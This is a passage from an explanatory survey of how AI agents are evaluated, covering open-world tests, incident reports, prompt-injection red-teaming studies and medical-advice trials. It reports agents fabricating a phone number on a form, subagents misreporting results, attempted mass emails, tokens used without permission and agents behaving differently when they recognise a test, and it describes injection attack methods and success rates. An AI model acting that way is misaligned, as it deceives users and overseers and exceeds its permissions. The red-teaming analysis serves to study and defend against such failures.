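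Usage logs also leave out people who can't afford the product. When Chang and colleagues ran their study, ChatGPT's live video had a daily limit and required an expensive subscription, so its logs from that time would contain nothing from blind people who couldn't afford it, however much they might have needed it.

Researchers can find and interview some of the people who don't use AI tools. *Sighted by Default* (2025) includes interviews with 15 visually impaired people, eight of whom had never used an AI tool. Such interviews can show what non-users need and why existing tools don't suit them. To find out whether an agent would help non-users, researchers would have to offer it to them and keep in touch with those who stopped using it.

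### Consent and recorded screens

A computer-use agent usually works from screenshots, so a log of its work can also record the user's screen. While filing the lunch receipt, the agent might capture a bank balance or an email about a colleague's illness. The employee can consent to sharing her own information but not her colleague's.

VizWiz shows how much data can be lost to this problem. A third of its 72,205 questions came from people who hadn't agreed to share them. Of the 48,169 that remained, Gurari and colleagues removed another 14,796. About half of these weren't usable questions. The other 7,319, or 15% of the shared questions, mostly contained or might have contained private information. Paid workers flagged 4,626 of them, and two specialists found the other 2,693. The specialists knew, for example, that a face might be reflected in a monitor, or that a local restaurant's menu could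 help identify the person who took the photo.

This filtering protects people but makes the remaining data less like real use. It removed prescriptions, financial statements and addressed letters, among the things blind people most need to read accurately. In the VisionPal study, 16.5% of entries contained sensitive content, and the app made the most errors when reading text. A public test built only from photos safe to publish could therefore make a system look more accurate than it is. Gurari and colleagues suggest creating artificial examples of the material they had to remove, much as MyPCBench later did with a fictional person's bank records and emails.

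Privacy also limits what researchers can measure. *I Can See Forever!* recorded only whether each task succeeded, because some participants didn't want to be filmed. Anthropic could study hundreds of thousands of sessions partly because no researcher read them, but that also meant nobody could check most of the labels. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues checked every answer against its photo, but only for 20 people who had agreed to this.

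Evaluators could let participants review each recording and delete it before anyone else sees it. They would then need to count the deletions and ask what kind of task each one involved, because people will probably delete recordings of medical and financial tasks more often than those of shopping lists. Review works less well for blind participants, who can't easily check what else a photo shows. For some tasks, software on the participant's own computer could compare the agent's result with the original document and send back only the outcome of the comparison. A researcher could then learn that the agent entered 28.80 instead of 23.80 without seeing the receipt.

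## Single long tasks in the real world, and incident reports

Most of the studies in the last section covered many short tasks. Some researchers instead give an agent one long task in the real world and read closely what it did. Kapoor and colleagues call this an open-world evaluation. An incident report also describes a single case in detail, but an unplanned one in which an agent did something harmful or unexpected. Both methods can reveal behaviour that no grader checks for, but they don't show how common it is.

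### Five dimensions

Kapoor and colleagues classify evaluations along five dimensions. An evaluation can count as open-world without meeting all of them.

| Dimension | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Sandbox | Live users, services or platforms |
| Duration | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks of human work, in many connected steps |
| Number of tasks | A large set | One or a few |
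| Human intervention | Only during setup | Allowed when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested |
| Method of judging | An average score | Close reading of the agent's logs |

Anthropic's C compiler experiment ran in a sandbox, but it belongs in this category because it was a single long task with human involvement and a qualitative assessment. Whether a task belongs can also depend on who grades it. OpenAI designed GDPval, a test of professional work, for expert graders, but people often report results from a version graded by a language model, which is much more like an ordinary benchmark.

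Kapoor and colleagues would count a new use of an agent as an evaluation only if someone systematically and publicly documented what the agent did. For example, Anthropic used agents to find security flaws in the Firefox browser, mainly so that the flaws could be fixed. That work would count only if it were documented in this way.

### An iPhone app for $1,000

Kapoor and colleagues started a project called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) to run open-world evaluations regularly. In the first, in 2026, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the code than in the other requirements for publishing, such as security certificates, a privacy policy on a public web page, Apple's questionnaires and any correspondence with its reviewers.

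The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, the harness that did well with Claude on the macOS benchmark. It had almost full control of a virtual Mac, along with email, GitHub and Apple developer accounts. The team mainly judged success by whether the app was published. They also counted how often people had to step in, separating interventions that no agent could have avoided from those caused by this agent's mistakes.

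They told the agent that it was being evaluated and that unnecessary requests for help would count against it. They reasoned that an agent that publishes an app has shown it can do so, whether or not it knew it was being tested. They also ran two rehearsals, stopping before submission to avoid adding to Apple's queue. Setting everything up took about eight hours of people's time and $50.

In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to build a breathing exercise app, publish a privacy policy, complete the forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. Development and submission cost about $25, and checking the review status every five minutes cost about another $975.

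Partway through the wait, the agent cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3 without prompting. It began delegating the checks to subagents, which didn't have to carry its whole history, and kept shorter memory files. At 12 checks an hour, the cost per check fell from about $2.90 to 25 cents. With OpenClaw's default interval of 30 minutes and the cheaper method, ten days of checking would have cost about $120. The $1,000 total is therefore a poor guide to what the next app would cost.

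People stepped in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or the test setup. For instance, Apple blocks software from approving certain security prompts, and OpenClaw crashed once and needed a manual restart. The only avoidable intervention came when the agent couldn't find the Apple credentials the team had already given it. After asking for help, it found a stored key and used it to resume checking the status without signing in.

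Leaving the crash out of the agent's record makes sense for measuring what the model can do. But a small business that left the same agent running over a weekend could have returned on Monday to find that it had stopped.

The agent also made a mistake that didn't require anyone to step in. It invented the contact phone number on Apple's form, using a range reserved for fiction. Apple approved the app anyway, and the team found out only when they reviewed the logs. A script that checked whether the app was in the store would have given this run full marks.

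Kapoor and colleagues suggest that the agent may have invented the number because their scoring rule discouraged requests for help. Knowing about the test may have little effect on whether an agent can publish an app, but it greatly affects whether the agent asks for help or makes something up. The run therefore can't show how often the agent would make something up for an ordinary user.

The finished app worked, apart from a sound switch that did nothing, and the agent's screenshot for the store listing had visible formatting errors. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the experiment doesn't show how the agent would have dealt with a rejection. The agent also spent nearly all of the ten days waiting, so the experiment is weaker evidence of sustained work than its length might suggest.

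### Two research papers in six days

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, much more demanding CRUX experiment. Agents were given the main research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for NeurIPS, a leading conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the original researchers without seeing their results. The work was mostly text and code, so the experiment is evidence about long projects and not about vision.

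Each agent again ran in OpenClaw, now with Claude Opus 4.8, and had six days, $3,000 for model use and computing credits for experiments. The agents handled the engineering well, repairing faults on rented machines, running hundreds of experiments and producing complete papers. But the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Among other mistakes, the agents had drawn broad conclusions from small or artificial datasets.

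Both agents settled on an approach too early. One planned about 42 hours of exploration but committed to a method after five hours. The other rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work. Each agent could send drafts to a reviewer subagent, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to redesign the research. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

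To check whether the harness was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. The result was similar, but this agent mismanaged its budget in a different way, spending the $3,000 in just over two days with almost 100 hours left.

Kirgis and colleagues contrast these failures with the iPhone app and suggest that agents handle engineering better than open-ended research. That is plausible, but part of the contrast may come from differences between the judges. Apple's reviewers approved the app despite a broken switch, while the researchers were grading work on questions they had spent months on. An experienced app designer might have rejected the app too.

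The researchers could also have been biased, since they knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), of the CRUX team, acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that their views on self-improving AI could affect how they run such studies, and say they would like people who disagree with them to join the core team.

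### A shop run by an agent

Kapoor and colleagues summarise an earlier open-world evaluation, Project Vend. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run a small shop in Anthropic's office for several weeks. Claudius managed stock, set prices and dealt with customers. It lost money because it planned poorly, made up information and gave excessive discounts.

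The second phase used newer models in several locations, and Anthropic reported a profit every week. But *Wall Street Journal* staff who were testing the agent's defences persuaded it to give stock away. Andon Labs has since started a third phase, in which an agent called Luna manages a shop in San Francisco on a three-year lease and is responsible for hiring staff and choosing products.

The giveaways showed how easily a determined customer could exploit the agent, which an owner who looked only at profits would have missed. The improvement between phases is also hard to attribute to the newer models, because the locations changed too.

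### Screens are harder than text

Kapoor and colleagues surveyed ten open-world evaluations, including the shop, and concluded that agents remained much less reliable at visual computer use than at text work. They report that the tasks agents can complete visually are 40 to 100 times shorter than those they can complete through text. If an agent could handle text tasks that take a person five hours, it could handle visual tasks that take a person at most three to seven and a half minutes.

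That ratio comes from a February 2026 Epoch AI piece in which Anson Ho tried agents on three of his own work tasks. In one, moving an article from Google Docs to two websites, the agents struggled with basic operations on the screen. Three tasks are too few for a precise ratio, and newer models may have narrowed the gap. But graphical interfaces also made basic tasks hard for agents in AI Village, a long-running project in which several agents pursue shared goals on their own computers.

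The iPhone experiment doesn't contradict this, because completing a job by avoiding the screen doesn't show that an agent could have used the screen. In the rehearsals, the agent worked mainly through the command line and a browser, and used screenshots and simulated clicks when a command got stuck waiting for permission. In the real run, it got past its sign-in problem by finding a key that made signing in unnecessary.

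### What one run can establish

One success shows that an agent can do a task, but it is weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed. If an agent succeeds on its only attempt, the 95% lower bound on its success rate is 5%, since an agent with that rate would still succeed one time in 20. Likewise, by the earlier calculation for rare failures, an agent that fails both of two independent runs could still have a success rate of up to 78%. The case against agents as researchers therefore rests much more on the reviews and logs, which show how the agents went wrong, than on the count of two rejections.

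Even a 5% success rate would matter to Apple. At that rate and $25 per submission, a spammer would pay about $500 for each published app and would have to set up the agent only once. Kapoor and colleagues see this kind of early warning as a main purpose of open-world evaluation. The exact success rate matters far more to a firm that needs its app in the store by a deadline, and one run isn't enough to tell whether the rate is 5% or 95%.

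Single runs can't reliably rank agents either. If agent A succeeds 80% of the time and agent B 50%, one attempt each has only a 40% chance of showing that A is better. There is a 10% chance that only B succeeds and a 50% chance that they get the same result. Where the budget allows, Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting repeated attempts, with measures such as pass@$k$ or the success rate per dollar.

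The logs of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so even close reading may miss something important. Readers can also disagree about what they have found. Kirgis and colleagues describe their agents as lacking creativity and judgement, but some of their co-authors blame faulty reasoning or say that the agents got stuck on an early idea.

Recording predictions before an experiment is useful because almost any outcome can look obvious afterwards. Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve collaborators before sharing any results. The collaborators' median estimate of a paper's chance of earning at least a weak acceptance was 30%, so the rejections were not a great surprise. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get caught in errors they couldn't resolve.

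### Six recommendations

Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations for open-world evaluations. The first is to state what ability the task is supposed to measure. Anthropic's compiler could compile the Linux kernel, which impressed people interested in how long agents can work productively. Others judged it as a product and noticed that it couldn't compile a "hello world" program without extra setup. Both reactions were reasonable, and a clearer statement of purpose would have prevented some of the argument.

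They also recommend analysing and publishing the agent's logs, and recording when, why and how people intervened. Readers who disagree with a decision, such as not counting the OpenClaw crash, can then use the record of interventions to work out a different total.

The fourth recommendation is to monitor the agent as it works, perhaps with a second agent that flags anything unusual. The CRUX team checked on its agent once a day, far too rarely to catch an invented phone number in a 45-minute submission. Monitors can also make mistakes, as in Lee's grocery test, where a safety monitor blocked the supermarket's own login page. Evaluators should therefore report what a monitor stopped as well as what it missed.

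The last two recommendations are to rehearse and to report costs. The CRUX team's rehearsals found faults in the setup that could otherwise have looked like faults in the agent. A cost breakdown is more useful than a total, since someone told only that the app cost $1,000 might conclude that mass submissions would be too expensive.

### Failures that nobody tested for

The invented phone number was a small incident in a planned test, and other projects have had incidents too. Kapoor and colleagues recount that agents in AI Village tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. In one of the research runs, the agent saved an access token, which works like a password, in the project's shared files. Kirgis and colleagues also found five cases in which subagents invented or misreported results. The main agent caught all five because it had instructions to check their work.

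A benchmark can only count the failures its makers thought to check for. Someone writing a charity fundraising task might not think to check for mass emails, and a team testing an agent's research skills has no obvious reason to check for exposed passwords. Reports of such incidents help other evaluators decide what to check for.

Some incidents can become repeatable tests. An evaluator could build a form that requires a phone number the agent doesn't have, run the task several hundred times, and count how often the agent asks for help, leaves the field blank or makes up a number. Half the runs could penalise requests for help, which would show whether the CRUX team's scoring rule had encouraged the agent to make up a number. XLANG Lab's side-effect checks in OSWorld 2.0 already caught a failure much like the exposed token.

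### The missing denominator

An incident report normally lacks a count of the times when nothing went wrong. If an agent is used $N$ times, causes harm with probability $p$ each time, and a share $d$ of the harmful cases are noticed and reported, the expected number of reports is

$$R = N\,p\,d$$

Three incident reports could come from 1,000 uses or from a million. They could also come from an agent that rarely causes harm but whose owner publishes every mistake, or from a more dangerous agent that nobody watches closely. Comparing two companies by their number of published incidents would therefore tend to make the one that monitors its agent less carefully look better.

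Even when the number of uses is known, it isn't always clear how to count the failures. Hundreds of attempted emails could be hundreds of separate bad decisions or one bad decision that the agent kept repeating. Separate bad decisions would suggest a widespread problem with judgement, while a limit on outgoing mail might be enough to contain a repeated one.

Evaluators can estimate how many problems they missed when reading logs. Suppose one reviewer finds ten problems, a second independently finds eight, and five appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the problems that the first one found, so her eight are probably about half of the total, which would be 16. Between them they found 13, so about three remain. The estimate will be too low if some problems are hard for anyone to spot, such as the phone number, which a reader could easily miss without knowing that the range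 was fictional.

Unlike incident reports, usage logs such as those in Anthropic's study of tool calls show the number of uses, but they often aren't enough to confirm harm. If a company published the number of sessions along with its incident reports, readers would have details of the incidents and a rough idea of how often they occur.

### Harm to people outside the test

Live tests affect people who never agreed to take part. Apple's reviewers spent time on an app that existed only for an experiment. If all of AI Village's emails had gone out, the recipients would have had no say either. Luna's employees applied for their jobs, but they depend on an experimental manager for their pay.

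The problem is worst when the purpose of the test is to show that harm is rare. By the rule of three, an evaluator who wants to show that an agent causes harm in fewer than a share $p$ of its runs needs about $3/p$ runs without any harm. If the agent's true rate is exactly $p$, the expected number of harmful runs during the test is

$$\frac{3}{p}\times p = 3$$

The answer is the same for any limit, because a stricter limit requires proportionally more runs. In a sandbox, the three failures would be log entries, but on live systems they could be wrong payments or leaked files, unless the evaluator stopped the test after the first.

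As a precaution, the CRUX team isolated the agent in a virtual machine, and Apple's rules required a person to approve the release. The team also told Apple about the results four weeks before publishing them, so that the company could prepare for spam. But by then, Apple's reviewers had already handled the app and its false phone number.

Evaluators can often keep much of the realism while reducing the risk. ClawBench blocks the final request before it reaches the shop, and a firm testing an expense agent could let it read real receipts but write to a copy of the ledger. For tasks that involve other people, the evaluator can ask their permission first, although colleagues who know an agent is writing to them may be more patient than a client would. An agent with an unrestricted email account could still write to someone the evaluator never thought to ask, so the test should limit which addresses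 the agent can email.

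## Red-teaming

In red-teaming, testers try to make an agent fail or cause harm so they can learn what an attacker could do with it without waiting for an incident. They usually work on isolated machines with invented data. Most red-teaming of computer-use agents concerns prompt injection.

### What an attack success rate estimates

Red-teaming estimates whether someone can find a failure with a given amount of effort, not how often users will encounter it. Suppose one in 100 malicious invoices gets past an expense agent. An employee who receives one malicious invoice faces a 1% risk, but an attacker who can send 100 different ones has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

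Testers can apply pass@$k$ to the attacker instead of the agent, measuring the share of scenarios that the attacker breaks in at least one of $k$ attempts. This share rises with $k$, so an attack success rate is hard to interpret unless the testers also report how many attempts they made per scenario.

A user's risk also depends on how often the agent encounters injections. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) cites a crawl by Khodayari and colleagues that found about 15,300 injections in 1.2 billion web addresses, or one in 78,000. If half of those worked, an agent reading random pages would follow one about every 157,000 pages. But agents don't read random pages, and the crawl presumably missed private inboxes and shared folders. Attackers would also plant more injections if they found them effective.

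Testers also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web agents, is often cited for a success rate of 58.3%. According to *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026), that figure counts runs in which the agent took an intermediate step towards the attacker's goal. The agent reached the goal in 0% to 17% of runs, depending on the model.

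### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Testers can write a fixed set of attacks in advance, or they can adapt each attack to the agent's responses until it works or the budget runs out. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in both ways and notes that adaptive attacks can take hundreds of runs per task.

A fixed set of attacks takes little work to run and gives every agent the same test, so it suits comparisons between versions. But developers can train against it, and real attackers won't stick to it. Adaptive testing is closer to what a determined attacker would do, but the result depends on the tester's skill and budget, so a low attack success rate could mean that the agent is robust or that the tester gave up early.

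The result from a fixed set of attacks can depend heavily on the mix of attacks in it. Seip and colleagues adapted or wrote 185 tasks in which an ordinary request leads a computer-use agent to planted malicious text. They grouped the tasks by how closely the attack was tied to the user's request and tested two models without added defences.

| Position of the attack | Tasks | Qwen3.8-27B | GPT-5.6 Luna |
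|---|---|---|---|
| Apart from what the agent needs for the task | 42 | 4.8% | 7.1% |
| In material that the agent has to read | 65 | 46.2% | 38.5% |
| In a value that the task calls for, such as a recipient | 78 | 43.6% | 38.5% |

The Qwen figures count an attack as successful if it worked in any of three runs, while GPT-5.6 Luna had one run per task. Someone who tested only the first group would conclude that both models were fairly safe. Seip and colleagues also noticed that some attacks in an earlier benchmark asked for long, complicated actions. An agent could appear to resist these attacks because they took too much work, so the new set includes attacks that need little effort.

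Human testers can think of new kinds of scenarios, while automated testers can try thousands of variations on a known one. Few studies compare the two directly, but OpenAI has compared its own automated tester with people, as discussed below.

### The June 2026 audit

Saban, of the AI evaluation company Patronus AI, asked whether published attacks on browser agents still work on newer models. Recent papers had reported success rates of 42% to 98%, mostly on models that had since been retired or on the most vulnerable model tested. One method succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o but only 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

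But the models' age doesn't explain all of the high rates. Saban's list of references gives a rate of 72% for the same method against the newer GPT-5, and in another study, attacks succeeded more often against Claude Sonnet 4.5 (60%) than against the older Sonnet 3.7 (42.9%).

None of the six papers in the audit had published all of its attack texts, so nobody could simply rerun the attacks. Saban also says that four of the six had both missing texts and a retired model, but the paper's own table lists only one study whose target was entirely unavailable.

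Saban therefore wrote new attacks by hand from the papers' descriptions and tried them on eight imitation websites, including a bank, a shop and an email service. The agents saw both screenshots and accessibility trees. On multi-step tasks, the attacks succeeded in 0 of 140 episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is 2.6%, slightly higher than the 3/$n$ rule gives because Saban used a two-sided interval.

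Of the benchmark's 793 episodes, 564 are single-step tests on older models, where attacks succeeded about 6.5% of the time. Going by the counts for each phase, Sonnet 4.6 accounts for 82 of the 140 and GPT-5.4 for 58, which gives separate upper bounds of about 4% and 6%. At least four of the 140 seem to have been checks without any attack.

Saban also left out 18 episodes on a banking task because the expected account balance was out of date. In two of them, the agent had obeyed the attack and stopped work early. Leaving them out lowers the attack success rate, though Saban calls the exclusion conservative. The outdated balance doesn't affect whether the agent obeyed the attack. With those episodes included, attacks succeeded in 2 of 158 episodes, with an upper bound of 4.5% on the success rate.

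### Why the zero doesn't travel far

The 2.6% bound applies to attacks and websites similar to those Saban created. Other results for the same two models were less reassuring.

In a separate test, Saban used 50 cases from an existing benchmark of attacks that appear on screen. The agents began to pursue the attacker's goal in six of them, including 1 of the 30 cases with pop-ups and 5 of the 20 with malicious content in messages and emails. Login pages mostly stopped the agents before any data got out, but a real attacker might be able to avoid that barrier. Saban also cites Anthropic's own browser tests, which allowed repeated attempts. In those tests, attacks succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 in 1.29% of scenarios, compared with 49.36% for Sonnet 4.5.

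Coding agents showed the largest contrast. Saban tested the same models with malicious "skills", files of instructions that a developer loads to help an agent with a job. One attack on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all 40 runs, but the average success rate across three attacks was 33.3%, so the other two never worked. Against GPT-5.4, the best attack succeeded in 79 of 100 runs, and the average across six was 66.8%.

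Saban plausibly concludes that developers have hardened their models mainly against attacks in the browser, but the tests differed in more than their setting. The coding attacks used different texts, a language model graded them, and Saban chose them from a collection of 54. An agent also has a better reason to follow a file its user installed than an instruction on a stranger's web page. Still, the comparison shows that buyers can't assume a model that resists attacks in a browser will resist them elsewhere.

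It is less clear why the published attacks did so much better than Saban's. Saban attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, which the earlier researchers had used to find wording that people wouldn't think of. Saban tried to test this with a simple automated attacker, which also failed in all 100 attempts. But the attacker had at most five tries at each combination of task and attack and cost about $10 to run, so the explanation remains untested. The paper first presents the result as a ceiling on what automated attackers can do, then more accurately calls it a floor.

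### GPT-Red

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. The company used about as much computing power to train it as it uses for the later training of its main products.

 

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5. During training, it received rewards for attacks that worked, while the models it attacked received rewards for resisting the attacks and finishing their original tasks. As those models improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

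The rules limited the attacking model to what an outsider might control, such as one search result or a few unprotected files. It could try an attack, read what the target model did and revise the attack. In some cases it saw the target model's full record, which an outside attacker normally couldn't see.

To compare GPT-Red with people, Wallace and colleagues used scenarios from a 2025 public competition. They replaced the contestants' attacks with new ones that models wrote against GPT-5.1. With a single attempt, an ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the contestants. It did better when it could practise on the target, and GPT-Red did best. But the scenarios were fixed, so the comparison doesn't measure skill at inventing new ones. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't try.

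GPT-Red can also attack through images. In these tests it had an image generator and could change only a set part of what the agent saw, such as an advertisement or a retrieved document. It produced a realistic coffee shop receipt containing an attack, similar to the lunch receipt in the expense example. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on images than on text, and the competition scenarios involve software tools, not screens. The comparison with people therefore provides little evidence about visual attacks.

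In a test on a working system, GPT-Red attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, which Andon Labs had built along similar lines to the shop in Project Vend. The vending machine's agent talks to customers in a chat app, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, getting the agent to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. The test shows that a well-prepared attacker could find these failures, but not how many customers would try or succeed.

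OpenAI built the attacker, chose the tests and ran them on its own models. It had good reason to look hard for failures, because it used them in training, but it also had an interest in showing that its newest model had improved.

### Whether fixing known failures prevents new ones

Developers usually respond to successful attacks by training the model to resist them. He et al. found that training against a more successful attacker doesn't necessarily make a model safer. They ran two automated attackers against Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and trained a separate copy of it on each attacker's successful attacks.

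| Attacker | Success rate during red-teaming | Success rate of the strongest new attack after training |
|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 68.75% | 47.5% |
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 27.5% |

PISmith found about twice as many successful attacks, but training on them left the model more vulnerable to attacks it hadn't seen. He et al. attribute this partly to repetition, because an attacker rewarded for success tends to reuse one idea in different words. Thousands of these attacks may therefore lead to the same fix.

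One training method rewards an attacker for finding different ideas. Adaptive attacks succeeded 0% to 10% of the time against three models trained with it, on a text-based benchmark. Its developers also ran the comparison, so an independent test would be useful.

Wallace and colleagues found the same repetition when they trained GPT-Red against a single model, and reduced it by training against many. They then trained GPT-5.6 on some of GPT-Red's attacks and held others back, including the strongest half of one set and all attacks on coding agents. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the held-back attacks, depending on the group. It resisted every human-written attack from the 2025 competition, but a few (under 4%) of the new attacks GPT-Red wrote for the same scenarios still worked, which testing on the fixed set alone would have missed.

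These results suggest that training protects against some new attacks as well as known ones. But GPT-5.6 differs from earlier models in other ways, so the training on GPT-Red's attacks may not account for the whole improvement. Because OpenAI used GPT-Red for both training and testing, the human-written attacks are a valuable check, even though they are a fixed set.

Developers can also limit what an attack can reach. In the system that Seip and colleagues built, the model that chooses the actions never receives the parts of the screen that outsiders could have written. The system checks any value taken from those parts against a source the user trusts. None of the attacks in their 185 tasks succeeded against it.

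The protection made the agent less useful. On 36 OSWorld tasks with no attack, Qwen3.8-27B completed 58.3% without the system and 30.6% with it, partly because some tasks depend on information that nobody can verify independently. The attacks were a fixed set, so the fact that none succeeded is weaker evidence of security than the design, which blocks whole routes of attack.

### Harm from ordinary requests

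Agents can cause harm even when nobody is attacking them. The agent that invented a phone number for Apple's form and the one that published a secret key in OSWorld 2.0 were both doing legitimate work. Saban cites an Anthropic report that calls Claude Opus 4.6 "too eager" in coding work, where it sent emails and used access tokens without permission. These cases show that such harm occurs, but not how often.

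One possible cause is that people leave things out of their requests. Seip and colleagues varied the level of detail in the requests for 65 of their tasks. A specific request named both the steps and the value to use, such as a software package and its version. A loose one described what the user wanted, such as a package for printing coloured text. A generic one told the agent to install whatever package an online discussion recommended. Seip and colleagues consider the loose request the most realistic.

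| Request | Tasks | Attacks that worked on Qwen3.8-27B | Attacks that worked on GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 14 | 50.0% | 42.9% |
| Loose | 26 | 46.2% | 38.5% |
| Specific | 25 | 44.0% | 36.0% |

The numbers of tasks are calculated from the percentages. The differences between types of request are tiny, although Seip and colleagues say that generic requests are the most susceptible. Each model would have had one fewer failure if attacks on generic requests had worked as rarely as those on specific ones. It is clearer that precise instructions gave little protection, since more than a third of attacks worked despite them.

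All of these runs contained planted malicious text, so they don't show how often ordinary requests cause harm without it. The same is true of OS-Blind, a benchmark by Ding and colleagues that Saban describes. It pairs harmless requests with harmful goals planted in the agent's environment, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out those goals 73% of the time.

To measure harm without an attacker, testers could run the same requests with and without the planted text and check both sets of runs for harmful side effects. If the agent did harm in 12% of runs with the text and 4% without it, the attack would account for eight percentage points. The other four would be the agent's own mistakes, which defences against attackers would not prevent.

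### Evaluation awareness

All of these tests rely on the agent behaving as it would in real use. It may behave differently if the model recognises that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that suspects a test might be more careful than usual, or it might take more risks because it concludes that nothing is real.

Test settings often contain signs that they are artificial. Seip and colleagues observed models correctly identify a supposed public website as a mock-up because its address was on the local machine. Some planted texts in the earlier benchmark were so obvious that models recognised them as attacks. In other tasks, the surrounding comments were unrelated to the user's request.

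Seip and colleagues gave the local sites realistic addresses, rewrote the conspicuous texts and filled the pages with relevant discussion. The sites still ran on isolated machines, so the changes didn't put anyone at risk. Saban instead used attack addresses ending in ".test", which is reserved for testing and not used by any public website. This is a sensible precaution, but it may have signaled to the models that they were being tested, an explanation for the zero that Saban doesn't consider.

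Neither study measured how much these clues changed the agents' behaviour. Seip and colleagues made several changes together, so their results can't separate the effect of realistic addresses from that of better-written attacks. Researchers could measure a clue's effect directly by running identical tasks with and without it, changing only a local address, for example, and comparing the rates of harm. Asking a model whether it noticed the test would measure recognition, but not how recognition affects behaviour.

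Red-teaming could substantially underestimate harm if an agent behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose an agent recognises a test in 60% of runs and does harm in 1% of those, but in 6% of the runs it takes to be real. The test would measure a harm rate of $0.6 \times 1\% + 0.4 \times 6\%$, or 3%, which is half the rate users would experience if the agent always took their requests to be real. Repeating the test would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the bias.

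## Evidence from medicine and driving

Mistakes in medicine and driving can injure people, so researchers in both fields have strong reasons to check whether a system that does well in tests also does well in use. The best medical evidence concerns people who describe a problem to a model and then interpret its answer. In driving, researchers can compare crash records from hundreds of millions of miles of automated driving with those of human drivers.

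### Medical advice for the public

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to judge medical scenarios between August and October 2024. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose what to do on a five-point scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right choice for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

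The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses.

When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They chose actions about as accurately as the control group but were significantly worse at naming relevant conditions. The phrase in the paper's abstract, "no better than the control group," is true but understates this difference. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition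 were 1.76 times higher, so if a third of the people using models named one, about 47% of the control group did.

### Where the information was lost

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one while talking to a participant | Participant's final answer included one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 35% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 35% |
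| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 35% |

On average, the rate fell by 26 points when a participant, rather than the researchers, described the case. It fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

Missing details explain part of the first drop. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 the participant's opening message left out important information. Participants mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. A doctor would have asked, since patients often don't know which symptoms matter. The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model advised one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

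As for the second drop, the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking suggestions at random. The scoring also put them at a disadvantage, because it favoured long lists by giving credit to any answer that contained a relevant condition. A participant who copied down every suggestion would have been right about 69% of the time. Real patients, however, have to decide which suggestions to act on.

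Scores on exam questions did not predict how well people did when using the models. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions, that covered the same conditions as the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right. Simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and their results for each scenario were unrelated to people's.

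This experiment used models that are now old, and it used them with text only. Participants weren't ill or frightened, and the scenarios covered common conditions, so the results could be different for someone with real chest pain. Newer models may also be better at asking for missing details, but testing whether that helps would take another experiment with people. Some newer models are still sensitive to how a case is described. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that GPT-5 abandoned a correct judgement in 5 of 40 cases after testers added a contradiction, while three other leading models kept theirs. All four were steadier at recognising which problem was most urgent.

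### Medical benchmarks with the images removed

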